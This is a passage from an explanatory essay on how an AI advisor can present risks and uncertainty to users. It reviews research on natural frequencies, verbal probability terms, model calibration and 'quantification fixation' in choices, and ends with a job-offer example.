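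In the "1 in so many" row, the denominator (the number after "in") changes, so a reader may see 25 and 17 and think 1 in 25 is the greater risk. If the denominator is always 100, a larger number always means more people. The time period also has to stay the same, because a one-year risk of clots can't be compared directly with a five-year risk of bleeding.

The last row of the table is a gain frame, which counts the people who avoid the harm, while the others are loss frames. Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which everybody took a placebo tablet. Of those who had read about side effects only in the usual negative frame, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who had read a positive frame, either alone or with the negative one. An advisor can give both frames in one sentence: "With the pill, about 4 in 100 people like you have a clot within a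 year and 96 don't."

The evidence for natural frequencies over percentages is modest. Yang and colleagues report two randomised web experiments, with 148 and 137 participants, that suggest some readers estimate risks more accurately from natural frequencies. They caution that no single format is best for every task. Using a natural frequency also means the writer has to say who is being counted, an advantage that doesn't depend on those experiments.

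### What the guidance recommends

Official guidance for medicine is similar. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are criteria for decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. Under the criteria applied in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, an aid should state which group of patients a probability describes and give the event rates, using the same time period and denominator for every option where feasible. It should also present the probabilities in more than one way, such as words, numbers and diagrams. According to *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, the IPDAS instrument for rating aids also covers stated uncertainty and balance between frames.

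Even decision aids often fall short of this. Of five aids rated in the hypertension review, three received the lowest mark on whether they offered more than one view of the probabilities, and two received it on whether they used the same time period across options. An advisor has an easier job in one respect, because a leaflet has to fit everybody, while an advisor can give a natural frequency first and then draw a chart or restate the risk if the user asks.

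The *Making Numbers Meaningful* reviews, by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, compare formats across a much larger set of experiments. They include studies that tested at least two formats on adults without medical training and measured how the formats affected what people felt, understood or did. A commentary on the findings concludes that there is, in the words of its title, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, so an advisor has no good reason yet to animate a chart. Ancker also worked on the review by Andreadis and colleagues, which advises health professionals to give numbers where possible and to avoid relying on words alone.

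### The case for words

Doctors still often use words instead of numbers. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors gave numbers or charts in 27% of visits about heart risk. Some doctors presumably believe numbers would confuse their patients, and many patients do have low numeracy, meaning they find it hard to work with numbers such as proportions.

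The trials don't fully resolve this concern, because few of the studies in the 2021 review reported enough about their participants to show whether people with little education or low numeracy interpret words and figures differently from others. Figures may help the average reader but be of no use to others.

Patients' preferences are mixed but mostly favour numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words. But among 210 cancer outpatients in one survey, only 16% wanted numbers alone, while 28% wanted words alone and 38% wanted both. Patients with the most at stake may want someone to explain what the number means.

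Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, supports that wish. According to the theory, people store information in two forms, the exact details and the gist, and tend to base decisions on the gist. A patient who reads that 13 in 100 people on treatment B need hospital care for a side effect may soon forget the 13 and remember "it could happen, but it probably won't". On this view, an exact figure helps a decision only if the reader gets the right gist from it, such as whether a 13 in 100 risk is high.

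That is a good argument for explaining figures, but a weak one for replacing them with "common" or "rare". A reader who takes "rare" to mean 1% does not get the same gist as one who takes it to mean 50%. People also get nearly the same gist from "very common" and "common", adjacent terms in the official vocabulary that the Commission meant for different risks. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang and colleagues describe, 84% thought a "very common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 in 10 people, and 81% thought the same of a "common" one.

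An advisor can express the gist in statements that the figures support and the user can check. "Most people on treatment B don't need hospital care" is true if fewer than 50 in 100 need it. "The pill prevents more clots than it causes bleeds, but a bleed may be worse for you" gives the gist of four numbers and lets the patient judge whether a bleed would be worse. Calling the risk "low" is more doubtful because it includes the advisor's opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

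*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vague word can also be an advantage when no precise probability is available. "Some patients find the infusions exhausting, but I found no study that counted them" is better than an invented 30%. But people also use vague words to be polite, to avoid blame, or because the news is bad. Readers who know this may adjust for it, and a writer can't reliably predict how. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two were equally prevalent. The studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled lean slightly the other way, with readers putting a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%.

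### Figures with words, and ranges

The Commission's 2009 guideline puts the word and the figure together, but the word still inflates readers' estimates. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. Those who saw a word next to the figure gave higher estimates for every side effect the researchers asked about, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Büchter and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the one trial of a combined format that they found, though they warn that they ran this analysis after the fact.

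These results concern the official labels, which readers already misunderstand. Labels that matched ordinary usage might do less harm, but Büchter and colleagues knew of no trial that compared any other words with figures. For now, an advisor adding words to "8 in 100" should probably describe the figure ("so most people don't get a fever") instead of labelling it.

An advisor can use one kind of range freely but should limit its use of the other, the band based on an official category. Some leaflets, for example, give the risk of a side effect as "up to 1 in 10 people" because it falls into such a category. The band doesn't show how good the evidence is, and it replaces a more exact figure that was available. In an experiment with 134 people reading about the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, exact frequencies led to better estimates than bands did for two of four side effects and for the overall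 risk of side effects.

The other kind of range shows how uncertain the estimate is, like the 8 to 21 in 100 calculated earlier for hospital care on treatment B. Rosen and colleagues suggest this kind too. Listeners usually take a round number such as 50 as approximate and a number such as 52 as exact, as Ulmer and colleagues note, but a range also shows them how approximate the estimate is.

People did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another, in Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Its 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, tested whether uncertain advice makes advisers seem incompetent, a fear that leads some to avoid ranges. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between human advisers.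 They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". Those who chose between advisers more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

An advisor would probably lose little credibility by saying "between 8 and 21 in 100, based on one small study", but it might lose some by saying "I'm not sure, but maybe 13 in 100". The second answer also gives the user less information. Still, training an advisor never to say "I'm not sure" would be a mistake, because sometimes it has no range to give.

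### What models mean by "possible"

AI advisors often use probability words such as "likely" and "possible", whether or not users want them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) investigated whether models and people mean the same thing by these words. They asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated this ten times. They compared the averages with a benchmark that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

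The models' numbers put the expressions in the same order as people's did and were almost identical to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models' numbers were generally higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people.

That gap depends partly on the benchmark. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%, so rather few interpret it as anything near the average of 37%. In the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, the average was 43%, which would nearly halve the gap. Either way, "possible" is a poor word for a probability. An advisor that knows something can happen but doesn't know how often should say both.

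The difference for "unlikely" is smaller but could matter more. If an advisor calls a side effect "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance, and the patient takes it to mean 15%, the patient will be a little too reassured. If the advisor calls recovery "unlikely", the same mismatch will make the patient a little too pessimistic. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that this upward shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones, but they don't regard it as established.

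This seems to contradict the leaflet trials, in which readers assumed a *higher* risk than the writer meant. The results probably differ because officials gave "common" and "rare" meanings that ordinary readers don't share, whereas models learned "likely" and "unlikely" mostly from ordinary writing. An advisor can still mislead a user by copying "common" from a drug leaflet, where it may mean a 2% risk, because the user may read it as 50%.

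Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a random number between 0 and 100, asked for a word that described that probability, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 and four small models were off by more than 25. Larger models in the same family were mostly more consistent. A company that runs a smaller, cheaper model behind its health chatbot therefore has more reason to make it state probabilities in numbers.

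All of this concerns words on their own, but in an actual answer it matters most how often the advisor is right when it writes "very likely". In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models use such words when answering questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and calculated which number for each word best predicted the result. For comparison, they compiled the meanings people gave 115 expressions in earlier studies.

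On a set of science questions, the probability that best matched GPT-4o's "almost certain" was 0.68, whereas people normally take the phrase to mean 0.92. For "very likely", the figures were 0.36 and 0.85, so a user who read the phrase in the normal way would have been far too confident in GPT-4o's answer.

The fitted numbers for individual words are somewhat suspect. GPT-4o's "likely" was assigned exactly zero, and "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" were all assigned 0.355, which looks more like a result of having few examples than a real pattern of speech. The broader finding is more convincing. When interpreted with their usual human meanings, GPT-4o's words predicted errors on a set of school mathematics problems worse than chance (0.41 on the measure Kumaran used, where 0.5 is chance). Using the fitted numbers raised the score to about 0.6, which is still poor.

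The two papers therefore don't conflict. A model can correctly match "very likely" to the chance people use it for, about 85%, and still write it in answers that are right much less often. The advisor can avoid this problem for an outcome probability by giving the figure from its source, but it usually has no such figure for its confidence in its own answer.

### How users read an advisor's confidence

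Users have to judge from the text how much to believe an answer, and they aren't good at it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions that models had answered, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgments with the models' internal probabilities for the same answers.

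People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how often the answers were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.6 on Kumaran's measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in how accurate the confidence is the "calibration gap", and the difference in how well it separates right answers from wrong ones the "discrimination gap".

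In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. An advisor that writes more than it needs to may therefore raise the user's confidence for no good reason.

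The three phrases about confidence worked much better, because people's confidence rose and fell with them. The researchers then simulated an advisor that says "I am not sure" only when it is unsure, by selecting the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability. Both gaps were smaller in these cases. But the participants who also answered the questions themselves did not get more of them right, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted. In real life, they could have looked up the answer or asked a doctor.

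The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all well behind current models. The result about readers probably still holds, since it depends on people as much as on models. The result also shows that plain words can be good enough for stating confidence, even though they are bad for stating outcome probabilities. Three levels of confidence can be very useful to someone who only needs to decide whether to check an answer.

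Percentages may look more informative than they are. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly use AI tools and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that was "85% confident". Most of them preferred the percentage to a label such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what it meant:

- an 85% chance that the answer is correct
- 85% of the answer is correct
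- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites
- the chatbot has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The last meaning is the most worrying because someone who believes it has no reason to check anything.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, sources combined with confident or doubtful language, or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

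The indicators had small effects. Answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, compared with 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference, so people relied on a label the researchers had assigned at random roughly as much as on anything they could see in the answer. People initially trusted percentages the least of all the formats, although percentages had been popular in the interviews.

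Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, which indicator they had seen no longer affected their trust. Trust rose a little after a right answer and fell sharply after a wrong one, especially when the wrong answer had been shown with high confidence. The experiment told people the truth within minutes, but a patient who takes the wrong dose may never find out that the answer was wrong. The indicator still matters for such a user, because their trust depends on their first impression.

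Participants were more doubtful about the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw. This could be healthy caution about a serious subject, or it could be because only the medical answers advised people to consult a healthcare professional. But the doubt was mild. Participants rated the medical answers 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy on average, even though half of the versions gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of the correct 100 mg.

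Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a model's answers, four of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, some saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the rest saw no uncertainty information. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

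The people who saw scores for each step may have felt that the checking had been done for them, like the interviewee who thought a confident chatbot had verified its answer. Moore (2026) reports in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are still overconfident on average, so it is risky to rely on a score instead of looking something up. An advisor that gives reasons instead of a score can also say which claim it doubts and who could settle it: "I'm less sure that your insurer covers treatment B, so call them before you decide." None of these experiments tested a sentence like that, but it is less open to the four readings of "85% confident", and it gives the user a next step.

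## How choices shift when only one factor has a number

To test whether a single number distorts a choice like the cancer patient's, researchers have to keep the options the same and change only the format. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) describes 21 such experiments with more than 23,000 participants.

The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Chicago and MIT, preregistered all 21 experiments, meaning it put its planned analysis on record before it had the data. In 20 of them, people shifted towards the option that was better on the factor shown as a number. The other experiment tested a rival explanation. When the figures were ordinary and readable, the shifts ranged from about 9 to 39 percentage points, and about half were larger than 20.

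### Same options, different formats

In a typical experiment, participants choose between two options, each of which is better on one factor. Each participant sees one factor, chosen at random, as a number and the other as an equivalent word, row of icons or partly filled bar. If the format made no difference, participants would choose each option at about the same rate whichever factor had the number.

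In the first experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had 3 stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had 5. Half the participants saw the price in dollars and the rating as star icons. The others saw the price as a row of cash symbols and the rating as a number. Everyone learned that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out that four cash symbols meant $400. Among participants who saw the rating as a number, 51.6% chose the Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the price as a number.

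The gap of 18.6 points has to come from people whose choice depended on the format, since someone who cares only about price would choose the Milton in either group. Knowledge at Wharton's *How numbers drive behavioral decision making* describes the finding as a strong preference for numbers over words. This is slightly inaccurate, because Chang and colleagues measured which hotel people chose, and people could dislike numbers and still show the effect.

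### The promotion experiment

The hotel experiment shows that the two groups chose differently, but not which group's choices the format distorted. To find that out, researchers need to know what people choose when both factors have the same format. Chang and colleagues added this comparison in an experiment where 2,000 participants imagined deciding which of two software engineers to promote.

One engineer had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. The other had an 80% likelihood of advancing and a 90% likelihood of staying. In words, the first engineer was "almost certain" to advance and "likely" to stay, and the second had a "very good chance" of advancing and was "highly likely" to stay. Participants who saw words also saw what percentage each phrase stood for.

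| Format | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both factors in figures | 27.9% |
| Both factors in words | 32.7% |
| Only advancement in figures | 44.2% |
| Only retention in figures | 21.8% |

The last two rows differ by 44.2 − 21.8 = 22.4 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 28). This means about 22 in 100 people would promote whichever engineer is better on the factor that has a number, assuming the number never pushes anyone toward the other engineer.

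The first two rows are the benchmark. They differ by 4.8 points, which could be chance, and their average is 30.3%. Measured from there, the two mixed formats moved choices in opposite directions:

- only advancement in figures: 44.2 − 30.3 = 13.9 points above the benchmark
- only retention in figures: 30.3 − 21.8 = 8.5 points below it

The split between the two depends on the benchmark. The distances are 16.3 and 6.1 points from the group that saw only figures, and 11.5 and 10.9 points from the group that saw only words. On either benchmark, giving only one factor a number shifted choices away from those made when the formats matched.

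Most people still chose the engineer who was more likely to stay, whatever the format. The number presumably swayed people who found the choice close, and it may have little effect on a user with a firm preference. But many people ask an advisor for help because they find the decision close.

The experiment also suggests fixing this by giving every factor the same format, but the cancer patient's advisor has no figure for daily life.

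### Choices with money at stake

People making an imaginary promotion decision lose nothing by choosing carelessly, so Chang and colleagues had 1,000 participants hire one of two real online workers. Participants earned five cents for each trivia question their hire had answered correctly. They didn't see the trivia scores, only the candidates' scores in two other games, the Math Game and the Angles Game. One score was shown as a number out of 10 and the other as a bar.

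When the maths score was shown as a number, 66.5% of participants hired the candidate who was better at maths, compared with 54.5% when the angles score was shown as a number. Although the Math Game actually tested how well people could rotate shapes in their minds, its scores predicted trivia scores better than the angles scores did. As a result, participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less, averaging about 26 cents rather than 28.

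People lost very little money, but this is the only experiment with a right answer. They did better when the more useful score was the one given as a number, so favouring the factor with a number isn't always a mistake. It is a mistake when that factor deserves less weight than people give it, and an advisor often can't tell whether it does.

The other real choice was which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar from the researchers. Charity Navigator, which rates charities, had scored the Natural Resources Defense Council higher for accountability and finance (96% against 85%) and the Nature Conservancy higher for culture and community (93% against 88%). Among 701 in-person participants, 56.7% chose the Council when only accountability was given as a number and 41.4% chose it when only culture was, so the format changed which charity most people chose.

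The gap was twice as large, 56.0% against 25.9%, among 602 adults who resembled the US population in age, race, region and education. The only evidence from people going about their ordinary business comes from a test on Facebook and Instagram, where users voted on which charity should get $1,000 and didn't know they were in an experiment. The gap there was smaller, with 48.3% choosing the Council when accountability was given as a number and 35.6% when culture was. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 voters and got 236, so chance could explain the difference.

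### Why numbers have an advantage

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to judge the difference between two values. To compare "likely" with "highly likely", a reader has to translate each phrase into a rough quantity first, whereas they can compare two figures by subtracting. On this account, people notice the size of a difference more when it is easy to work out, and they give more weight to factors whose differences they notice.

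If numbers have an advantage because they are easy to compare, numbers that are hard to compare should lose it. The researchers tested this with 2,000 people who chose between two park projects, one with a higher score for benefit to the community and the other with a higher score for efficiency. Some people saw the scores as 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92, which people in a pretest had found far harder to use.

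| Form of the figure | Chose the higher-benefit park when benefit was the figure | Chose it when efficiency was the figure | Shift towards the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/100 and 25/100 | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 points |
| 51/68 and 23/92 | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 points |

The awkward fractions removed the effect and slightly reversed it. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* report a second experiment in which writing scores of 90 and 75 out of 100 as 63/70 and 39/52 only reduced the shift, from 33.8 points to 24.8. Making numbers harder to compare therefore weakens the effect but doesn't reliably remove it. It would also be a bad way to advise anyone, since the user would understand the figure less.

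*People at ease with numbers.* The national sample of charity donors also rated how comfortable they were with numbers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and took a short test of how well they actually handled them. The shift grew with comfort. For a person whose comfort score is *s*, the fitted line is roughly

shift = 30 + 10 × (*s* − average *s*) percentage points

Someone one point above the average would show a shift of about 40 points, and someone one point below it about 20. Scores on the test made no clear difference. Patients who struggle with numbers may misunderstand a survival figure, but those who like numbers seem more likely to base their whole decision on it. A user who asks for "just the data" could therefore be especially prone to this bias, though an advisor might assume they are safe from it.

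In two further experiments, people rated how easy each piece of information was to use, and how comfortable and confident they had felt using it. They rated numbers higher than bars or words. However, accounting for these ratings reduced the shift only from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other. Felt ease, as the researchers measured it, explains perhaps 14% to 18% of the effect. People gave the ratings after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice.

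*Large and small gaps.* The experiments that used bars offer another hint, although the researchers didn't design them for this comparison.

| Choice | Scores, out of 100 | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Park project | 75 and 25 | 9 points |
| Paid hiring | 80 and 50, or 80 and 40 | 12 points |
| Park project, bars with tick marks | 90 and 75 | 28 points |
| Conference location | 71 and 55 | 29 or 30 points, in two experiments |
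| Park project, second version | 90 and 75 | 34 points |
| Used car | 91 and 74 | 39 points |

The shift was small where the gap between the scores was wide, as comparison fluency would predict. Anyone can see that a bar three-quarters full beats one that is a quarter full, so a figure adds little, but the difference between 71 and 55 is harder to judge by eye. The scenarios also differ in other ways, and the charity choices fit the pattern badly because their gaps were narrow but their shifts ranged from 13 to 30 points. Still, the pattern suggests that a number has the greatest advantage when the options differ on the competing factor in a way that is real but hard to see.

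In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), economists measured how hard it is to trade off the features of two options and tested the measure on more than 66,000 decisions. Harder trade-offs led to less consistent choices. In one set of problems, the rate of inconsistent choices ranged from 16% to nearly 30%, depending on the difficulty. The background review in *Adapt/Exchange decisions depend on structural and surface features* (2024) concludes that people fall back on simple rules when a format makes options hard to compare. Choosing by the only factor with a number would be one such rule, but neither paper tested it.

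### Rival explanations

Several simpler explanations might account for the results, and Chang and colleagues tested most of the plausible ones.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Figures seem more precise | Gave some people a range, such as $25 to $45 instead of $35 | The shift was about 20 points with either |
| Words are ambiguous | Showed a key translating each word into a figure | The shift was still 17 points |
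| People misread bars or hurry | Added tick marks and a 10-second wait | The shift was still 28 points |
| Figures are more familiar | Compared grades such as "A" with "93–97%" | The shift was still 15 points |
| A figure suggests that a factor is important | Asked which of two factors mattered more | 72% named cost when it was the figure, and 76% when it was not |
| People misjudge gaps between bars | Asked people to compare the gaps before choosing | 78% correctly called them equal, and the shift didn't change reliably |
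| Figures are easier to remember | Asked people to recall the values afterwards | They recalled 93% of figures and 92% of icons |

The result for ranges matters most to an advisor, because a range such as "8 to 21 in 100" probably won't stop people from giving the number more weight than a factor described in words. The result for the key matters almost as much. People who could see that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3 still favoured the factor shown as 5 and 3.

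Some of the tests are weaker than the table suggests. In a second version of the promotion choice, participants said what percentages they took the words to mean. The typical answers were 90% for "almost certain", which stood for 95%, and 75% for "likely", which stood for 70%. Both errors made the engineers look more alike. When described in words, the gap on advancement seemed to be 10 points instead of 15, and the gap on retention 15 instead of 20. Someone who simply weighed the gaps as they understood them would reasonably have leaned towards the factor given in figures.

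Misreading can't be the main cause, though. In one of the conference experiments, people read the bars almost perfectly, seeing 55 as 55 and 71 as 70 or 71, and the shift was still 29.5 points. More likely, the promotion experiment somewhat overstates the effect of format alone.

The test of importance also has a gap. Participants saw an example listing with the values left blank, such as "$XX" beside a row of empty icons, and said whether cost or distance mattered more. This reasonably imitates a restaurant website. But if users interpret an advisor's figures the way Zhang and Schwarz's participants interpreted a shop's, they might assume that the advisor gave a figure for survival because survival matters most. No one seems to have tested this.

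Chang and colleagues did not test whether people trust numbers more, and they list this as a question for later research. Ellen Peters, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, told a TribLive columnist about a study in which people were much more likely to share posts about climate change if the posts contained numbers, apparently because the numbers made them seem more trustworthy. If trust does play a part, it would add as much weight to a score an advisor invented as to a measured frequency.

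The same column advises people with something to sell to put a number on whatever they want others to value and use words for whatever they want others to ignore. Such a pitch could mislead even if every statement in it were true. An advisor may do the same unintentionally by quoting whatever figures are available.

### Earlier work on evaluability

The idea that people neglect what they can't easily judge is older. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) studied how preferences can reverse depending on whether people see two options together or one at a time. In one study, Hsee asked people to evaluate two second-hand music dictionaries from 1993, one that had 10,000 entries and looked new, and another that had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

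People who saw only one of the two music dictionaries tended to value the intact one more, but people who saw both preferred the one with a torn cover, which had more entries. Hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains that the advantage of having more entries becomes obvious once the two are side by side, and the cover no longer seems to matter much. The same reversal tends to occur with a politician who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and one who would create 1,000 and has a clean record.

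Hsee (1998) found that when people judged two dinner sets separately, they rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one. A later review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and Max Bazerman found such reversals in many studies.

This earlier work shows that a number can also have too little influence. A patient who hears only that median survival on treatment B is 11 months may not know whether that is good, and may decide based on the nausea or the tablets instead. If the patient also sees a figure of 14 months for another treatment, survival becomes the easiest factor to use. The same facts could therefore lead to different decisions depending on whether an advisor describes treatments one at a time or side by side.

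In Hsee's later theory, three things make a factor easy to evaluate: seeing the options together, knowing the range of possible values, and having a natural sense of the scale, as people do for temperature. Chang and colleagues kept these the same across formats and still found that choices shifted, so they propose a fourth, comparison fluency, which is how easily people can compare the options. They think people can evaluate the factor that has no number well, but less easily.

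One of Chang and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account neatly. In a variation on the hotel experiment, participants saw a single hotel and said whether they would book it. For the Luxe, 72.4% said yes when only the rating was a number, and 40.2% when only the price was. For the Milton, the format made no reliable difference. Participants had no second hotel to compare, so ease of comparison between options can't explain the large shift for the Luxe. They did know the range of prices and ratings, and may have compared the hotel with that. Or "$400" may look more expensive than four small cash symbols. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility for their experiments with icons, and it is one reason they later switched to words and bars.

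They also build on a 2009 paper about product specifications by Hsee and three co-authors, citing it for the point that people value even superfluous figures and don't consider what a figure leaves out. For example, a shopper might choose a camera for its megapixels without asking which one takes better pictures. An advisor that adds a match score to a comparison of two candidates may create the same problem, because the score is easy to compare even if it measures nothing useful.

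None of this shows which choice is right. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether people's judgments are reliable when they see options separately, together, or in neither case, and concludes that the experiments can't settle the question. A milder version of the question applies to the promotion experiment. Choices under matching formats are a sensible benchmark because they hardly varied between figures and words, but this consistency doesn't prove that they reflect what people really want.

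### How far the findings apply

Every experiment on quantification fixation described here comes from the same group of researchers. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published critique or independent replication. The size and number of the experiments make it unlikely that the basic effect is a fluke, but the original team chose all the scenarios, and other researchers might find some in which the effect is weak or absent.

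Most participants spent two or three minutes on an online survey, often paid about 30 cents, and chose between two options that differed on two factors. A patient may think about a treatment for weeks and discuss it with family. More time could help, although the ten-second wait did not. It could also give the patient more chances to repeat the number, which is easier to repeat than a description.

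None of these choices was medical. The experiment closest to the cancer patient's choice is *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025), which asked US adults to judge programmes for treating an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved a larger percentage of patients, and the other spared them a symptom such as chest pain or migraine. The study gave survival as a percentage and described the symptom in words.

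Participants asked which programme was more ethical to fund chose the one with higher survival in 57% of cases. Others saw the same programmes with one survival figure left blank, and filled in the number that would make the two equally ethical. Their answers implied a preference for higher survival in 85% of cases. People who had to answer with a number gave more weight to the factor that was already a number. An advisor that asks "How many extra months would make the infusions worth it?" may therefore elicit a different preference than one that asks which treatment the patient would rather have.

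The 57% also shows that a factor described in words can compete with one given as a number, at least when it is painful and the question is a moral one. Lemli and Landy cite research in which people who simply choose between options tend to favour the one that is better on an emotionally charged quality, even if the other has the better figure. This is compatible with quantification fixation, although it looks like the opposite. Those studies compare different factors, such as lives and suffering, and one may have more influence because people care about it more, whereas Chang and colleagues compare the same factor in different formats. Lemli and Landy didn't vary the format, so their experiment can't show how many people would have chosen differently if the symptom had come with a figure.

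Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect could disappear or reverse when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as in moral decisions or a choice between romantic partners. People might then deliberately ignore the number. End-of-life decisions could well be like this for some patients but not others.

Another limit of these experiments is that every factor had a number behind it, even when the screen showed a plain word, icon or bar. "Excellent" meant 5 out of 5, and a bar four-fifths full meant 8 out of 10. A description such as "On most days the patient can cook, walk and see friends" has no hidden score. People might neglect it even more than a bar, because it is harder to compare, or they might give it more weight, because it is concrete and they can imagine it. The experiments also included no stories, though the researchers acknowledge that the story of a single victim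 can move people more than statistics about many.

The participants read a fixed page instead of consulting an AI advisor, so they couldn't ask what "excellent" meant or what a typical week on treatment B would be like. An advisor can answer such questions, which might make the description as easy to use as the figure. But it can also repeat "three months longer" in every reply, which might give the figure more influence.

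## Presenting measured and unmeasured factors side by side

Suppose a user has two job offers for similar work in the same city, one from an insurer at $92,000 a year and one from a retailer at $80,000. The user has spent half an hour with each team. At the insurer, people work alone most of the day and save questions for a weekly meeting. At the retailer, a colleague checks everyone's work daily, and new staff have a mentor for six months. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of choice because salary is easier to present as a number than company culture is.

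An advisor could describe both the salaries and the teams in words, rate both, or give the salaries and describe how the teams differ. It could also ask about the user's priorities before showing the salaries, or withhold the salaries until the user asks for them. No experiment seems to have compared all five.

### Only words, or only ratings

The advisor might describe both factors in words, as in "The insurer pays noticeably more, and the retailer's team is noticeably more supportive." Neither factor then has the advantage of being a number. The promotion experiment gives this some support, because its two matching formats led to similar choices. But its participants had a key to the phrases. The advisor's user doesn't have one, so "noticeably more" could mean $3,000 or $30,000.

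A verbal comparison can also be slanted towards one side, as in "somewhat more pay and a far more supportive team". The user can look up the salaries in the offer letters, so the vagueness mostly wastes time. The vagueness is more harmful when the advisor is the user's only source for a figure. Using words alone makes sense only if neither factor has a figure worth giving.

An advisor using ratings could give the insurer 8 out of 10 for pay and 5 for team, and the retailer 6 for pay and 9 for team. This makes both factors equally easy to compare. However, the pay ratings replace two exact figures with vaguer ones, and the team ratings look like measurements but are guesses based on half an hour's acquaintance. A user who adds the ratings gets 13 for the insurer and 15 for the retailer. If the advisor had guessed 6 and 8 for the teams, the totals would have tied at 14. Adding the ratings also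 assumes that a point for pay is worth as much to the user as a point for team, which the user never said.

Warning the user that the ratings are rough may not help much. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report with the ranking and clearly stated that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to Sally Engle Merry, readers largely ignored the report, and governments became intent on raising their rank even though no concrete reward depended on it.

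### Figures, with the other difference spelled out

The advisor could instead give each factor in the most informative form available:

> "The insurer pays $92,000 and the retailer $80,000, a difference of $1,000 a month before tax. At the insurer you'd work alone most of the day and save questions for a weekly meeting. At the retailer a colleague would check your work every day, and you'd have a mentor for six months. If you got stuck, you might wait days for help at the insurer and minutes at the retailer."

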